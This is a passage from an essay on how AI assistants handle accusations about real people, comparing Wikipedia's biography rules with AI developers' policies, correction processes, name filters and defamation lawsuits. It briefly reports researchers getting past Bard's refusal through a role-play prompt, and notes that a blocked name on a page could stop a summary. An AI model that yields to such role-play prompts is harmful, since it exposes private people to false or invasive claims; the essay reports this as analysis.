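An assistant that used Wikipedia's list of source ratings would also face the complaints that the list is politically biased. *What did Elon change?* compared the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia using both Wikipedia's ratings and scores that combine several expert ratings of news sites. By the combined scores, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to sites in the upper part of the scale. Wikipedia's own ratings also favoured Wikipedia, so the choice of list made little difference to this comparison. It could still matter a great deal when an assistant is checking a claim about one politician against one newspaper.

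The bigger problem is that neither set of ratings covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite. The only source on a private person may be a local newspaper, which is unlikely to be on any list. The assistant could look for named reporters, an address and published corrections, but a fake news site can imitate all of these. It should probably not repeat an accusation based on a single unrated source. This would leave out some true accusations, particularly in countries whose newspapers the raters don't read.

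A developer that starts with public ratings should publish any changes it makes to them, with its reasons. The novelist could then find out why the assistant trusted the newspaper that accused her, and argue that it shouldn't have.

### When the source is Wikipedia

An assistant that searches for the novelist will often find her Wikipedia biography first. The biography may be a good enough source for her birthplace, but not for an accusation. Wikipedia's editors don't accept one Wikipedia article as a source for another, and the sources an article cites don't always support its claims. The assistant should therefore open the newspaper article in the footnote and check the accusation against it. If the assistant can't read the source, perhaps because it is a book or behind a paywall, it should find another source or leave the accusation out.

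The assistant should also fetch the current version of the biography. A developer may have trained the model on a copy from last year, or stored a copy to make searches faster, so the assistant could repeat an accusation that an editor has since removed as poorly sourced. If the accusation is missing from the current page, that is a good reason to leave it out.

Finally, the assistant shouldn't count copies of Wikipedia as separate sources. In late 2025, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and others copied it without saying so. *What did Elon change?* found an article about an Indian power station that had no such notice but shared Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". The footnotes wouldn't reveal this copying, because only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations went to Wikipedia or its sister sites. A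 program has to compare the texts to detect it.

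## Public figures, private people and people accused of crimes

An accusation can have an excellent source and still not belong on Wikipedia. Suppose police arrest a man for stealing from the charity he works for, and a careful local newspaper reports it. If he is the mayor and other newspapers follow up the story, editors will add the arrest to his biography. If he is our novelist's brother and has never sought attention, they will probably leave it out of every article, including hers.

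### How protection varies from person to person

Public figures get the least protection under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy. Editors should document what the many reliable sources on them have published, including relevant allegations that the subject would prefer to keep out. Several newspapers will usually check a story about a mayor, and voters can use the information.

Low-profile people get more protection. The Wikipedia essay *Who is a low-profile individual* defines them as people who have been covered by reliable sources without seeking the attention, often because of one event. Someone who gives scheduled interviews as an expert is probably not low-profile, even if hardly anyone has heard of them. For low-profile people, editors should include only what is relevant to the reason they are notable. If a shopkeeper led a campaign to save a library, the article on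 the library can mention the campaign but not the shopkeeper's bankruptcy. According to the policy, low-profile people also have extra legal protection in many countries.

Editors generally avoid writing a biography of someone known for a single event if reliable sources cover the person only in connection with that event, the person is likely to remain low-profile, and either the event wasn't significant or the person's part in it was small or poorly documented. When all three conditions are met, they write about the event instead and redirect the person's name there. John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate Ronald Reagan, has a biography because the event was significant and his part in it was substantial and well documented. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, people who write biographies of those known for one event tend to pad them with birthplaces, hobbies and family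 background because they have little else to say.

Editors sometimes leave out the name too, and often should if few sources have published it or if someone, such as a court, has deliberately concealed it, provided that readers lose little context. Publication in a scholarly book is a stronger reason to include a name than a brief mention in the news. That makes sense because a reporter may name a witness as a matter of routine, while a historian writing ten years later has usually decided that the name matters.

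Even accurate, well-sourced detail can hurt victims, so editors should cut an article back rather than take part in "prolonging the victimization". Under the Wikipedia guideline *Notability (people)*, a victim who can't be covered in an existing article gets a separate one only if they had a large role in a well-documented historic event. The same test applies to people who were wrongly accused or convicted, who might otherwise have a permanent page about something they didn't do.

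Relatives didn't choose to be related to a public figure. Editors may name them if a reliable source does and the name helps readers understand the subject, but they usually remove the names of children who aren't notable themselves. The essay on avoiding harm discusses the arrest of a US president's daughter for underage drinking. It suggests asking whether mainstream sources have covered the matter over an extended period, whether the information is definite, and whether it would get more space than it deserves. Her arrest passed this test, but it wasn't supposed to dominate her article. The claim about the novelist's brother would fail on the first question, since one local report is fleeting coverage. The essay recommends including a fact that passes on all three questions and removing one that fails on all three. It doesn't cover mixed cases, which editors are most likely to argue about.

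For people accused of crimes, the policy starts from the presumption of innocence. Until a court convicts someone who isn't a public figure, editors must "seriously consider" leaving out of any article material that suggests the person committed a crime or was accused of one. An arrest shows only that the police suspected somebody, and an article that mentions it may appear at the top of search results long after prosecutors drop the case. The rule also covers mugshots, because they imply a charge, and editors need a top-quality source that links a mugshot to the particular incident. If courts reach results that seem to conflict, editors have to explain both. The policy's example is O. J. Simpson, whom one jury acquitted of murder and another held liable for the same deaths in a civil trial.

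The policy can also cover people who have recently died, for six months, a year or at most two years. This extension mainly applies to contentious material that affects their living relatives, such as details of a possible suicide or a gruesome crime.

### The killing of Iryna Zarutska

On 22 August 2025 a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police arrested a suspect as he left the train, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The city's transit agency released surveillance footage two weeks later, and volunteers started a Wikipedia article the next day.

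On Sunday, an editor proposed deleting the article about the Charlotte killing for lack of notability. Spector (2025), in *Wikipedia editors attempted to delete Charlotte murder article*, reported that editors also argued over whether to mention the suspect's race, whether to call him a "career criminal", and whether to write "killing" or "murder". One editor removed the suspect's name, citing the rule on people accused of crimes. The article went through nearly 350 edits in just over a day. Editors decided to keep it, but on Monday it still didn't name the suspect.

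The rule's wording had become slightly stricter since May 2024. The version Spector quotes makes an exception only if a court has convicted the person "for that crime". The suspect had been to prison for robbery, but that didn't make it more acceptable to present him as Zarutska's killer.

IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Faces Backlash Over Attempt to Delete Page on Ukrainian Refugee's Killing* (2025) collected furious posts accusing Wikipedia of "erasing" her. Critics thought national news organisations had buried the story because the victim was white and the suspect black, and that Wikipedia was now doing the same. The conservative outlet Blaze News made this case in *Wikipedia editors are trying to scrub the record clean*. One of the outlet's editors argued that the killing was obviously significant, since the president and the governor had commented on it and the suspect was free only because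 of decisions by public officials. The article also quotes the talk page, where somebody said it was standard not to name suspects and another Wikipedia editor replied, "Unless his name is Kyle Rittenhouse." Rittenhouse became famous for shooting three people during a protest in 2020, and a jury later acquitted him.

Defenders of the editors said they were following ordinary rules. A 2026 post in a newsletter about Wikipedia, *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?*, explains that the article about George Floyd had "Killing" in its title until a court convicted a police officer of murdering him. The Zarutska article kept "Killing" because nobody had been convicted. White, a writer who also edits Wikipedia, quotes the journalist Stephen Harrison, who says the critics left out how volunteers responded when the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead that September. They protected Kirk's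 biography and took only minutes or seconds to delete edits suggesting he had deserved to die. Harrison thinks right-wing coverage is meant to undermine Wikipedia rather than explain it.

The critics treated two decisions as one, though editors made them for different reasons. The proposal to delete the article was about whether enough reliable sources had covered the killing. By Blaze News's own account, CNN first reported the killing on Monday morning, and NBC, ABC and the Associated Press followed later that day. The proposal was at least arguable on Sunday but very weak by Monday evening. Editors who wait for national coverage will be as late as the national press, whatever the reason for its delay. People who believe the press ignores some victims therefore have a fair complaint about Wikipedia too, even if every editor acts in good faith.

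The complaint about inconsistency also has some merit. In early 2026 Wikipedia had a biography under the name of the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and it described him as accused. The wording "seriously consider" lets editors treat two suspects differently, and people who already distrust them will assume a political motive. Article titles aren't always consistent either. Editors renamed the article on Kirk's death "Assassination of Charlie Kirk" before any conviction, because good sources increasingly used that word. According to the newsletter, courts decide what counts as murder, whereas society decides what counts as an assassination. But most readers would consider an assassination a kind of murder.

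Readers lost little when the article left out the suspect's name, because they could find it in any news report and even in the titles of the sources in the article's footnotes. For the same reason, the omission can hardly have helped him. Editors could still have covered the political question of why he was free by reporting his previous convictions, though readers would have needed his name to check the court records. Wikipedia's reputation suffered more, because an ordinary privacy decision looked like a cover-up.

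A conviction may also never come. Doctors at a state hospital found the suspect unfit for trial in December 2025, and a federal court reached the same conclusion in June 2026. The article has since named him as the accused, but its title still begins with "Killing".

Wikipedia's rule on people accused of crimes does the most good for someone like a novelist's brother who has been named in one local newspaper, because a Wikipedia article would make his name much easier to find. In a case the whole country is discussing, the rule protects almost nobody and looks worst. Editors can't tell on the first day which kind of case they have. They should leave the name out at first and reconsider as coverage grows, because they can easily add it a week later but can't make readers forget it.

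### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), includes a commitment to safeguard individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". That wording fits users better than the people they ask about, since a novelist isn't interacting with an assistant when a stranger asks it about her.

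Other parts of the document fit her better. According to Zvi's outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version has a separate rule headed "Protect people's privacy". It also classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, which the assistant may transform but not otherwise provide. So if the novelist pastes in a letter from her doctor, the assistant can translate it for her, but it shouldn't tell a stranger about her illness. In a post about an updated version, OpenAI wrote that its models should never give detailed instructions for violating somebody's privacy, but should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully.

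Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, and says in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it generally prefers cultivating good values to imposing strict rules. According to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the constitution's ethical standards include privacy, protection from harm, the rule of law and access to information, but it no longer mentions human rights, whereas the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 12 of that declaration covers attacks on reputation as well as interference with privacy, so the 2023 version referred to something closer to Wikipedia's concerns.

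This table matches Wikipedia's categories with the nearest of these general principles. The fit is loose in places.

| Person | What Wikipedia's editors do | Nearest OpenAI principle | Nearest Anthropic principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public figure | Include relevant, well-documented allegations | Answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully | Access to information |
| Low-profile person, or one known for a single event | Include only what is relevant to their notability, often without a biography | Protect people's privacy | Privacy |
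| Victim | Cut details that would prolong the harm | Protect people's privacy | Protection from harm |
| Relative | Omit the name unless it is sourced and relevant | Restrict sensitive personal data | Privacy |
| Accused but not convicted | Seriously consider omitting the accusation, unless they are a public figure | Protect people's privacy | Rule of law, protection from harm |
| Recently dead | Keep applying the policy for up to two years | Protect people's privacy (for the relatives) | Protection from harm |

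A principle such as "protect people's privacy" doesn't settle whether an assistant may mention the arrest of the novelist's brother. A newspaper has reported the arrest, so in one sense it isn't private. Giving people access to information is a reason to mention it, and protecting the brother from harm is a reason not to. Wikipedia's rule is fairly clear here because it depends on whether the brother is a public figure and whether a court has convicted him, both of which editors can look up.

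Anthropic's constitution lists three situations in which clear rules work better than judgement: when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, and when having no firm rule would encourage manipulation. Accusations against private people seem to meet all three conditions. Somebody can lose a job over a false one. Models sometimes confuse two people even when they have learned the facts that distinguish them, as Hu and colleagues found with scientists. And the researchers who asked Google's Bard about a member of their own team got round its refusal by telling it to be a great private investigator. By Anthropic's own test, then, there is a good case for a fixed rule like Wikipedia's.

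Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The novelist can't know which kind of model somebody used to look her up.

### Can a model tell how public somebody is?

To use Wikipedia's categories, an assistant would have to work out which one applies, often from only a name and a question. The simplest method is to count the search results for the name, but this could classify a teenager as a public figure because strangers' jokes about them produced thousands of results, even though the policy is meant to protect such people. It could also miss a self-appointed expert who gives interviews to anyone who asks but has few search results.

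An assistant would do better to look for evidence that the person sought attention, for example by running for office, publishing a book or appearing regularly on television. Models can recognise most such evidence when a search finds it. They would have more trouble with a man whom a reporter stopped outside his house, because he also appears in the press answering questions, without having sought attention. If the search finds no such evidence, the assistant should treat the person as private. This will make it too cautious about some minor public figures, but it can reclassify them when the user supplies a relevant source.

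Shared names make this harder, but the content of a question is evidence about whom the user means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator has the same name as several private people, and 950 of every 1,000 questions containing that name are about her. An assistant that always assumes the user means the senator will identify the right person 95% of the time. But if one of those 950 questions asks whether she pays her rent on time, and ten of the other 50 ask the same about a private person, the assistant will identify the wrong person in ten of the 11 questions about rent.

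If the assistant isn't sure which person the user means, it should ask, but it should word the question carefully. A landlord checking an applicant who is asked "Do you mean the senator or the convicted fraudster?" may start to suspect the applicant of fraud, even if the applicant is neither person. "Do you mean the senator?" is enough. If the user replies with a street and an employer, the assistant can identify the right person more reliably, but someone the user has to identify that way is probably a private person.

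Someone correctly classed as a public figure is still a private person in some parts of life. A novelist, for example, is public as an author but private as a patient or tenant. An assistant should therefore consider the topic as well as the person, much as Wikipedia's editors do when they ask whether a fact is relevant to someone's notability.

### People who become news overnight

A model's training data contains nothing about someone who was unknown until this morning. The assistant has to search, possibly when the sources are least reliable. In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis. By the time the newsletter on Wikipedia's use of "murder" described the article on the killing, 207 accounts had edited it 1,020 times, and editors had renamed it twice in about a day and a half. An assistant that fetched such a page would get whichever version was live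 at that moment.

In the first days after a crime, an assistant should name a suspect only if the police or prosecutors have done so and several reliable outlets have reported it, and it should give the date of its information. If a user asks who killed Zarutska, a good answer today is that prosecutors have charged a man with her murder, that a federal court has found him unfit for trial, and that nobody has been convicted. The assistant can give his name if the user asks for it, since it has now been widely reported.

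Wikipedia's editors mostly decide whether an article about a crime should name somebody. Assistants also get the reverse question, when a user names a person and asks what is known about them. If an employer asks about the novelist's brother, the assistant shouldn't mention the arrest, because the brother is a private person, no court has convicted him, and the employer hadn't heard of it.

A model is more likely to have learned about an arrest than about a later acquittal, because a newspaper may report the arrest on its front page and the acquittal in a single paragraph or not at all. Before mentioning an old arrest, an assistant should search for the outcome. If it can't find one and the person is private, it should leave the arrest out. If the person is a public figure, it can report the arrest and add that it found no outcome.

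### Tenants, journalists and stalkers

Some people have good reasons to ask about private individuals. For example, a tenant about to pay a deposit wants to know whether the landlord has cheated other tenants. The landlord may never have spoken to a reporter, so under Wikipedia's rules an article would contain almost nothing about him. That suits an encyclopedia, whose readers mostly don't need to know about him, but without the information the tenant could lose a month's rent.

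An assistant can't check who is asking, and a man looking for a former partner can say he is a tenant. The assistant should therefore give the same answer whatever reason the user offers, and decide what to share by what the information is for. How the landlord treats tenants is part of his business, so the assistant can report what a newspaper or housing authority has found about it. His home address, his divorce and his children's school have nothing to do with the deposit, so the assistant should leave them out whoever asks.

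Wikipedia's ban on court records may be too strict here. An editor who cites a lawsuit shows every reader an untested accusation. An assistant can tell the tenant which public register lists housing cases and how to search it, without making an accusation. The tenant can then compare the address in a case with the one on the lease, which an assistant working only from a name couldn't do. The tenant should also know that filing a case doesn't prove the accusation. Helping somebody search is riskier if they want a home address, so the assistant should limit its help to records about the landlord's business.

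Journalists need to discuss unproven accusations. If a reporter pastes in a complaint against a private person, refusing to summarise it protects nobody, because the reporter already has it. OpenAI's exception for transforming restricted content would cover the summary. The summary must add nothing, though, and the assistant needs the actual text, since ChatGPT invented the accusation against Walters when it had only a link. The assistant should also attribute each accusation to the complaint, in case the reporter copies a sentence into an article.

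### When an assistant refuses to answer

An assistant should give a sourced answer to a voter who asks whether a politician has a fraud conviction. Refusing every question about crimes is the easiest way to avoid defaming anybody, but it also protects people who have committed them. An assistant that refuses the voter's question does the same thing as an editor who removes a well-documented scandal because the politician dislikes it. Blocking particular names is even cruder, because it also stops the assistant from discussing everybody else with the same name.

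A refusal can also harm the person it is supposed to protect. If an assistant tells an employer that one applicant has no reported convictions, but says of the next that it can't discuss the matter, the employer will conclude that the second applicant has one. The assistant should therefore refuse to discuss the arrests of private people whether or not it has found any, and explain that it does so for everyone. This will withhold some true and useful information, including the fact that some people have clean records.

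A developer checking whether an assistant gets this balance right would have to count wrongful refusals about public figures separately from wrongful disclosures about private ones. OpenAI's PersonQA test can't do this on its own, because it doesn't measure whether a model should have answered. A model that correctly reported the arrest of the novelist's brother would look accurate on the test.

A better test would ask the assistant the same question about the same offence several times, changing only the person: a convicted senator, an accused senator, a convicted private person, an accused private person, and an innocent person who shares a name with one of them. The assistant should answer the questions about both senators, making clear that the accusation against the second is unproven. It should normally decline to discuss the accused private person, and it should never attribute someone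 else's offence to the innocent namesake. The answer about the convicted private person is the hardest to grade, because the right response depends on how serious and how old the offence is and why it matters to the user. Developers could use invented people and newspaper articles to keep real people's arrests out of the benchmark.

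## How people can get an assistant's false claims corrected

People usually learn of an assistant's false claim about them only after somebody else has read it. Suppose a festival organiser who is thinking of inviting our novelist asks ChatGPT about her. ChatGPT replies that a court found she had plagiarised her first book, and includes a made-up quotation from a newspaper. Two critics did accuse her of plagiarism, but the court case involved the children's author who shares her name. The organiser sends her the answer and asks what happened.

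### What OpenAI asks for

The novelist can fill in a form on OpenAI's privacy website, even if she has no account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, she must list the personal details that appear in answers, link to the chats that contain them, explain why OpenAI should remove the details, and prove her identity, for example with a passport.

The link may be the hardest part. The organiser can share the chat, but an organiser who simply invited somebody else would have left her with nothing to link to. She could try to get the same answer herself, but this may fail, as it did for Mark Walters.

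OpenAI then weighs nine factors, none of which is decisive by itself. They include the novelist's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, the public interest and the effect on her. Accuracy is only one of the nine, and information that is clearly wrong "may weigh in favour of removal". Her profession could count against her, because OpenAI thinks information about somebody's professional activities is more likely to remain relevant, and the plagiarism accusation is about her work as a novelist.

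The novelist should also send reliable evidence that the claim is wrong, because OpenAI "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". This reverses Wikipedia's burden of evidence, because she has to show that no court ruled against her. This answer happened to include a quotation, which helps her because anyone can search the newspaper for it.

If OpenAI grants a person's removal request, it stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't promise to replace the false statement with a true one, and the removal doesn't affect search engines or other websites. If OpenAI refuses, the person can complain to their local data-protection authority, if there is one.

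OpenAI bases this form on privacy laws such as the European Union's. Americans can use the same website, but OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) promises only to consider their requests "based on applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". So OpenAI can refuse if no law requires the correction or if it doesn't know how to make it.

OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It completed 75,560 of them at least in part, or nearly 99%, and denied 1,066. The average response took less than 72 hours. The Wikimedia Foundation granted four of its 664 requests that year. But OpenAI's total isn't limited to false claims in answers. It may consist mostly of users correcting details in their own accounts, since the only reason OpenAI gives for denials is that it couldn't verify the account. Nobody outside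 the company can tell how many requests came from people in the novelist's position.

Other companies have offered similar ways to request corrections. Google accepts requests to correct personal data in Gemini's answers where privacy law gives people that right, and has a separate form for legal complaints, which the Munich publishers used. In 2025 Meta asked people to include the prompt and a screenshot of the answer in its form. Anthropic promised in its privacy policy to make reasonable efforts to correct false statements about people, but warned that this might not be technically feasible. None of the three seems to publish how many such requests it grants.

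### Retraining, editing and blocking

If OpenAI accepts the novelist's complaint, it can change its training data, change its existing model, or check answers before users see them.

Retraining a large model from scratch takes months, so no company will do it for one person. Retraining might also fail to remove the false claim. If the claim came from a web page, the developer could leave that page out of the next training run, but no page states that a court ruled against our novelist. The model produced that claim by combining real facts about two people. Removing the pages about her could lead to more false claims, because models fabricate more about people who rarely appear in their training data.

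Model editing is quicker. The developer finds the internal numbers, or weights, that most affect the model's answer about a particular fact and adjusts them to change that answer. But facts are connected, so if the model no longer states that a court ruled against the novelist, it should also stop giving the judgment as the reason she changed publishers. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that editing methods often changed one fact without changing others that depended on it. Putting the corrected fact into the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights.

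Removing knowledge from a model can also be temporary. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the forgotten facts that the retraining left out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) brought back forgotten knowledge without retraining, by storing the model's weights less precisely, which companies commonly do to make models cheaper to run. When the knowledge had been removed with methods designed to keep the model useful, the share of it that the model retained rose from 21% to 83%.

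Newer methods may do better, and neither experiment involved correcting an accusation against a real person. But both suggest that a developer who edits a model should retest the correction after every later change to the model. Otherwise, the developer may tell the novelist that the problem is fixed and then accidentally bring it back.

Blocking uses a separate program to check each answer and stop the ones that contain the false claim, without changing the model. The correction keeps working when the company replaces the model, as long as it applies the same list of blocked claims to the new model and to all its other products. Blocking can't protect the novelist from copies of a model that other people download and run themselves.

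### ChatGPT's name filters

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found that several other names had the same effect, including those of an Australian mayor and an American law professor who had both publicly complained that ChatGPT falsely accused them of serious misconduct. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write that name again.

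A name filter is very good at preventing false claims about a person, but it also prevents true ones, because the assistant can't mention the person at all. ChatGPT had wrongly described the mayor as one of the guilty parties in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Once the filter blocked his name, ChatGPT couldn't tell users that he was the whistleblower.

Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. A teacher couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a pupil called David Mayer, and the pupil couldn't ask for help with a job application. Someone might also be able to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page just by putting a blocked name on it.

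The main attraction of a filter like this is probably that OpenAI could have built it in an afternoon. It is harder to block one claim about a person without blocking everything else about them.

### How notice-and-blocking would work

Eugene Volokh proposes this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. In the novelist's case it would go roughly like this:

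1. She tells OpenAI which claim is false and how to check. The newspaper never printed the quotation, and there is no judgment against her.
2. An employee searches the newspaper's archive and the court records and finds that she is right.
3. The employee adds the claim to a table of statements that ChatGPT shouldn't make.
4. From then on, a program compares ChatGPT's draft answers with the table and deletes any statement that matches. Nobody has to change the model.
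5. If OpenAI doesn't do this fairly promptly and ChatGPT repeats the claim, she can sue, and OpenAI can no longer reply that it didn't know.

A complaint matters because public figures have to prove actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI had reason to know that the answer about Walters was false, but a company that receives a complaint does. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, concludes that it would probably be enough to show that the company knew about a specific falsehood and didn't take reasonable steps against it.

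The proposal also protects companies that take reasonable steps after a complaint. They would not be liable for knowing defamation, even if the filter sometimes fails, but they could still face a claim that they designed the assistant carelessly.

Volokh compares AI companies to bookshops. A bookseller doesn't write or edit the books, but can be liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a particular libel. Volokh thinks an AI company should be at least as liable, because its own program composed the statement. But the duty is harder for an AI company than the comparison suggests, because a bookseller can take the book off the shelf, and every copy has the same words.

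### Why the filter gets some answers wrong

ChatGPT will seldom repeat a false claim in exactly the same words. Consider three sentences it might write about the novelist:

- "A court found that she plagiarised her first book."
- "Judges ruled against her for copying another writer's work."
- "No court found that she plagiarised her first book."

A filter that matches the first sentence's wording will miss the second, which makes the same false claim but shares hardly any words with it, and may block the third, which is true but differs from the first by one word. A better filter compares meanings, but it still has to account for small words like "no" and "alleged" and identify whether "she" is the novelist or the children's author, who did lose in court.

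The designer can choose how closely an answer must resemble the false claim before the filter blocks it. A looser match blocks more rewordings of the claim but also more true statements. Volokh acknowledges both kinds of error and thinks modern language systems can keep them reasonably rare.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT writes 10,000 answers a month that contain the novelist's name. Without a filter, 200 would repeat the false claim about the court, 300 would accurately describe the critics' accusation or the other author's case, and 9,500 would be about something else.

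| Filter | False answers blocked | False answers missed | True answers blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact wording | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Meaning | 180 | 20 | 150 |
| Name | 200 | 0 | 9,800 |

Only 55% of the answers that the meaning filter blocks are false, but letting a false answer through does more harm than blocking a true one. The earlier calculation about plagiarism put the harm of a false accusation at 190 and the benefit to readers of a true one at 10. By those figures, switching from the exact-wording filter to the meaning filter prevents 19,000 in harm by blocking another 100 false answers, and loses 1,500 in benefit by blocking another 150 true ones. Switching again to the name filter blocks only 20 more false answers, which prevents 3,800 in harm, but it also blocks 9,650 more true ones. Even if each of those true answers is worth only 1, the second switch does more harm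 than good.

The meaning filter still lets through 20 false answers a month, and one of them might reach the next festival organiser. Volokh replies that the law should require reasonable steps, not perfect ones. He also points out that most damage occurs when people innocently ask about someone by name. He adds that few people will deliberately trick the filter, and those who do will know not to trust the result. That is true, but the filter can miss a rewording even when nobody is trying to trick it.

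The company should also decide what the user sees when the filter blocks something. An answer that breaks off after the novelist's name looks as if there is something to hide. Having the model write the answer again with the correct information in its prompt would be better, and this method did best in Cohen and colleagues' tests.

### Cost, abuse and disputed facts

Volokh argues that AI companies should have to check complaints even though it costs money, because newspapers have to check disputed claims too. A reporter who calls somebody about an accusation and hears that it is false can't just ignore the denial and publish. He cites a 1989 Supreme Court case that a newspaper lost partly because its staff hadn't listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. He adds that AI companies already filter answers for other purposes, so they can hardly claim that they are unable to filter.

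A company of OpenAI's size could probably handle the number of complaints. If 1% of OpenAI's 76,626 correction requests in 2024 had been about false claims in answers, its staff would have had to check about two a day. At 10%, they would have had to check about 21 a day. Both percentages are hypothetical, and people would complain more if they knew that complaining worked.

Smaller companies have more reason to worry. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh takes seriously the concerns that they won't be able to get insurance, that juries will misjudge technical evidence, and that cautious companies will make their assistants avoid real people altogether. He replies that the law generally expects other industries to pay for the injuries their products cause, and that Congress can grant AI companies immunity if it wants to. But he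 finds it hard to decide whether companies should be liable for careless design. Holding them liable after a complaint is easier to justify, because they can avoid liability by dealing with the complaint.

A bigger problem is that people can abuse the process by reporting true claims as false. A politician convicted of fraud could report the conviction as a fabrication. Under Volokh's rule, OpenAI can safely reject that complaint, because a true statement isn't libel. But OpenAI has to find out that the statement is true, and blocking it without checking costs less. Blocking it also avoids a possible lawsuit from the politician, and voters who never learn about the conviction won't sue.

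People can abuse a system for reporting false claims, as they already do with copyright notices. American law protects websites from liability if they promptly remove material after a copyright notice, so they tend to remove it even when the notice is unfounded. The person who posted the material can object and get it restored. Volokh promises a comparison with these rules in his draft but doesn't make it, and he offers no solution to abuse. The copyright safeguard can't simply be applied to ChatGPT, because no one posted its answer and so no one will object when it is removed.

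OpenAI could reduce abuse of correction requests by blocking a claim only after an employee has looked for a source that supports it and found none. If the employee finds a newspaper report of a politician's conviction, for example, the claim about the conviction stays. Wikipedia has the same burden of evidence, but places it on the editor who wants to restore a deleted claim.

Volokh thinks a company shouldn't have to investigate a disputed accusation if its assistant accurately repeated it from a credible source. OpenAI would only have to check whether ChatGPT claimed more than the newspaper did, not whether the novelist copied anything.

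In two lawsuits filed in 2026, a businessman sued Google and X's AI company over answers stating that a court had found him responsible for fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud in a civil case, but according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the court appears to have ruled only that he had failed to register an offering of crypto tokens. He then settled without admitting or denying the accusations. He alleges that both companies' systems kept repeating the claim after he told the companies about it. An employee of either company could check the claim by reading the ruling, without investigating his business.

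### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI products had repeatedly generated false claims that he had committed crimes and other misconduct. In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. The allegations described below have not yet been proved.

Starbuck alleges that he first complained about Google's chatbot Bard in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google's official accounts and its chief executive. An employee contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails. He posted again on 22 February 2024, after Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned.

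Google's legal department then received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 answers that he says Google's systems gave after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. Google hasn't argued that any of the answers was true. After he sued, a spokesperson said that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

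Google argued that the case should be dismissed because Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 answers, hadn't shown actual malice, and hadn't shown any harm of the kind required by the law of Tennessee, where he lives.

The judge rejected all three, mainly because a plaintiff in Delaware only has to describe something possible at this stage. On the first point, Starbuck relied partly on an answer from Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on this answer. That seems right, and a language model normally has no access to such a figure. But the judge thought the figure was possible on the evidence so far. Starbuck also described two people who had asked him about accusations they had read.

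The ruling on actual malice is more important for anyone who complains to an AI company. Neither side had given the judge copies of the two letters, so she didn't know which claims they mentioned. She wrote that the letters might have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and that those people might have been able to act but didn't. Google replied that the letters had gone to its lawyers and not its engineers. The judge didn't rule out that the lawyers were among the people responsible.

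Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at the company acted with actual malice, because the law doesn't accept proof that it existed somewhere in the company. If a complaint counts only when it reaches someone who can fix the problem, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from those people. A court that accepts Volokh's proposal should therefore treat a complaint to the company's official channel as notice to whoever runs the filter.

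Much remains undecided. For this motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory and didn't rely on Section 230. The judge put off deciding what effect Google's warnings had, because she had no evidence of what users had seen. She distinguished the Walters case because the judge there had seen the evidence before ruling. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have prevented the answers. She found no authority requiring that so early in a case, but the question of how Google could have prevented them will have to come up, and Volokh's proposal tries to answer it.

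Meta settled a similar lawsuit by Starbuck in August 2025, and he went on to advise the company about bias in AI. Most people can't get a correction this way, or by publishing an open letter in The New Yorker as Philip Roth did.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case tests more directly whether a correction lasts. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In the series, he befriends another prisoner, who is serving a life sentence, to get a confession from him.

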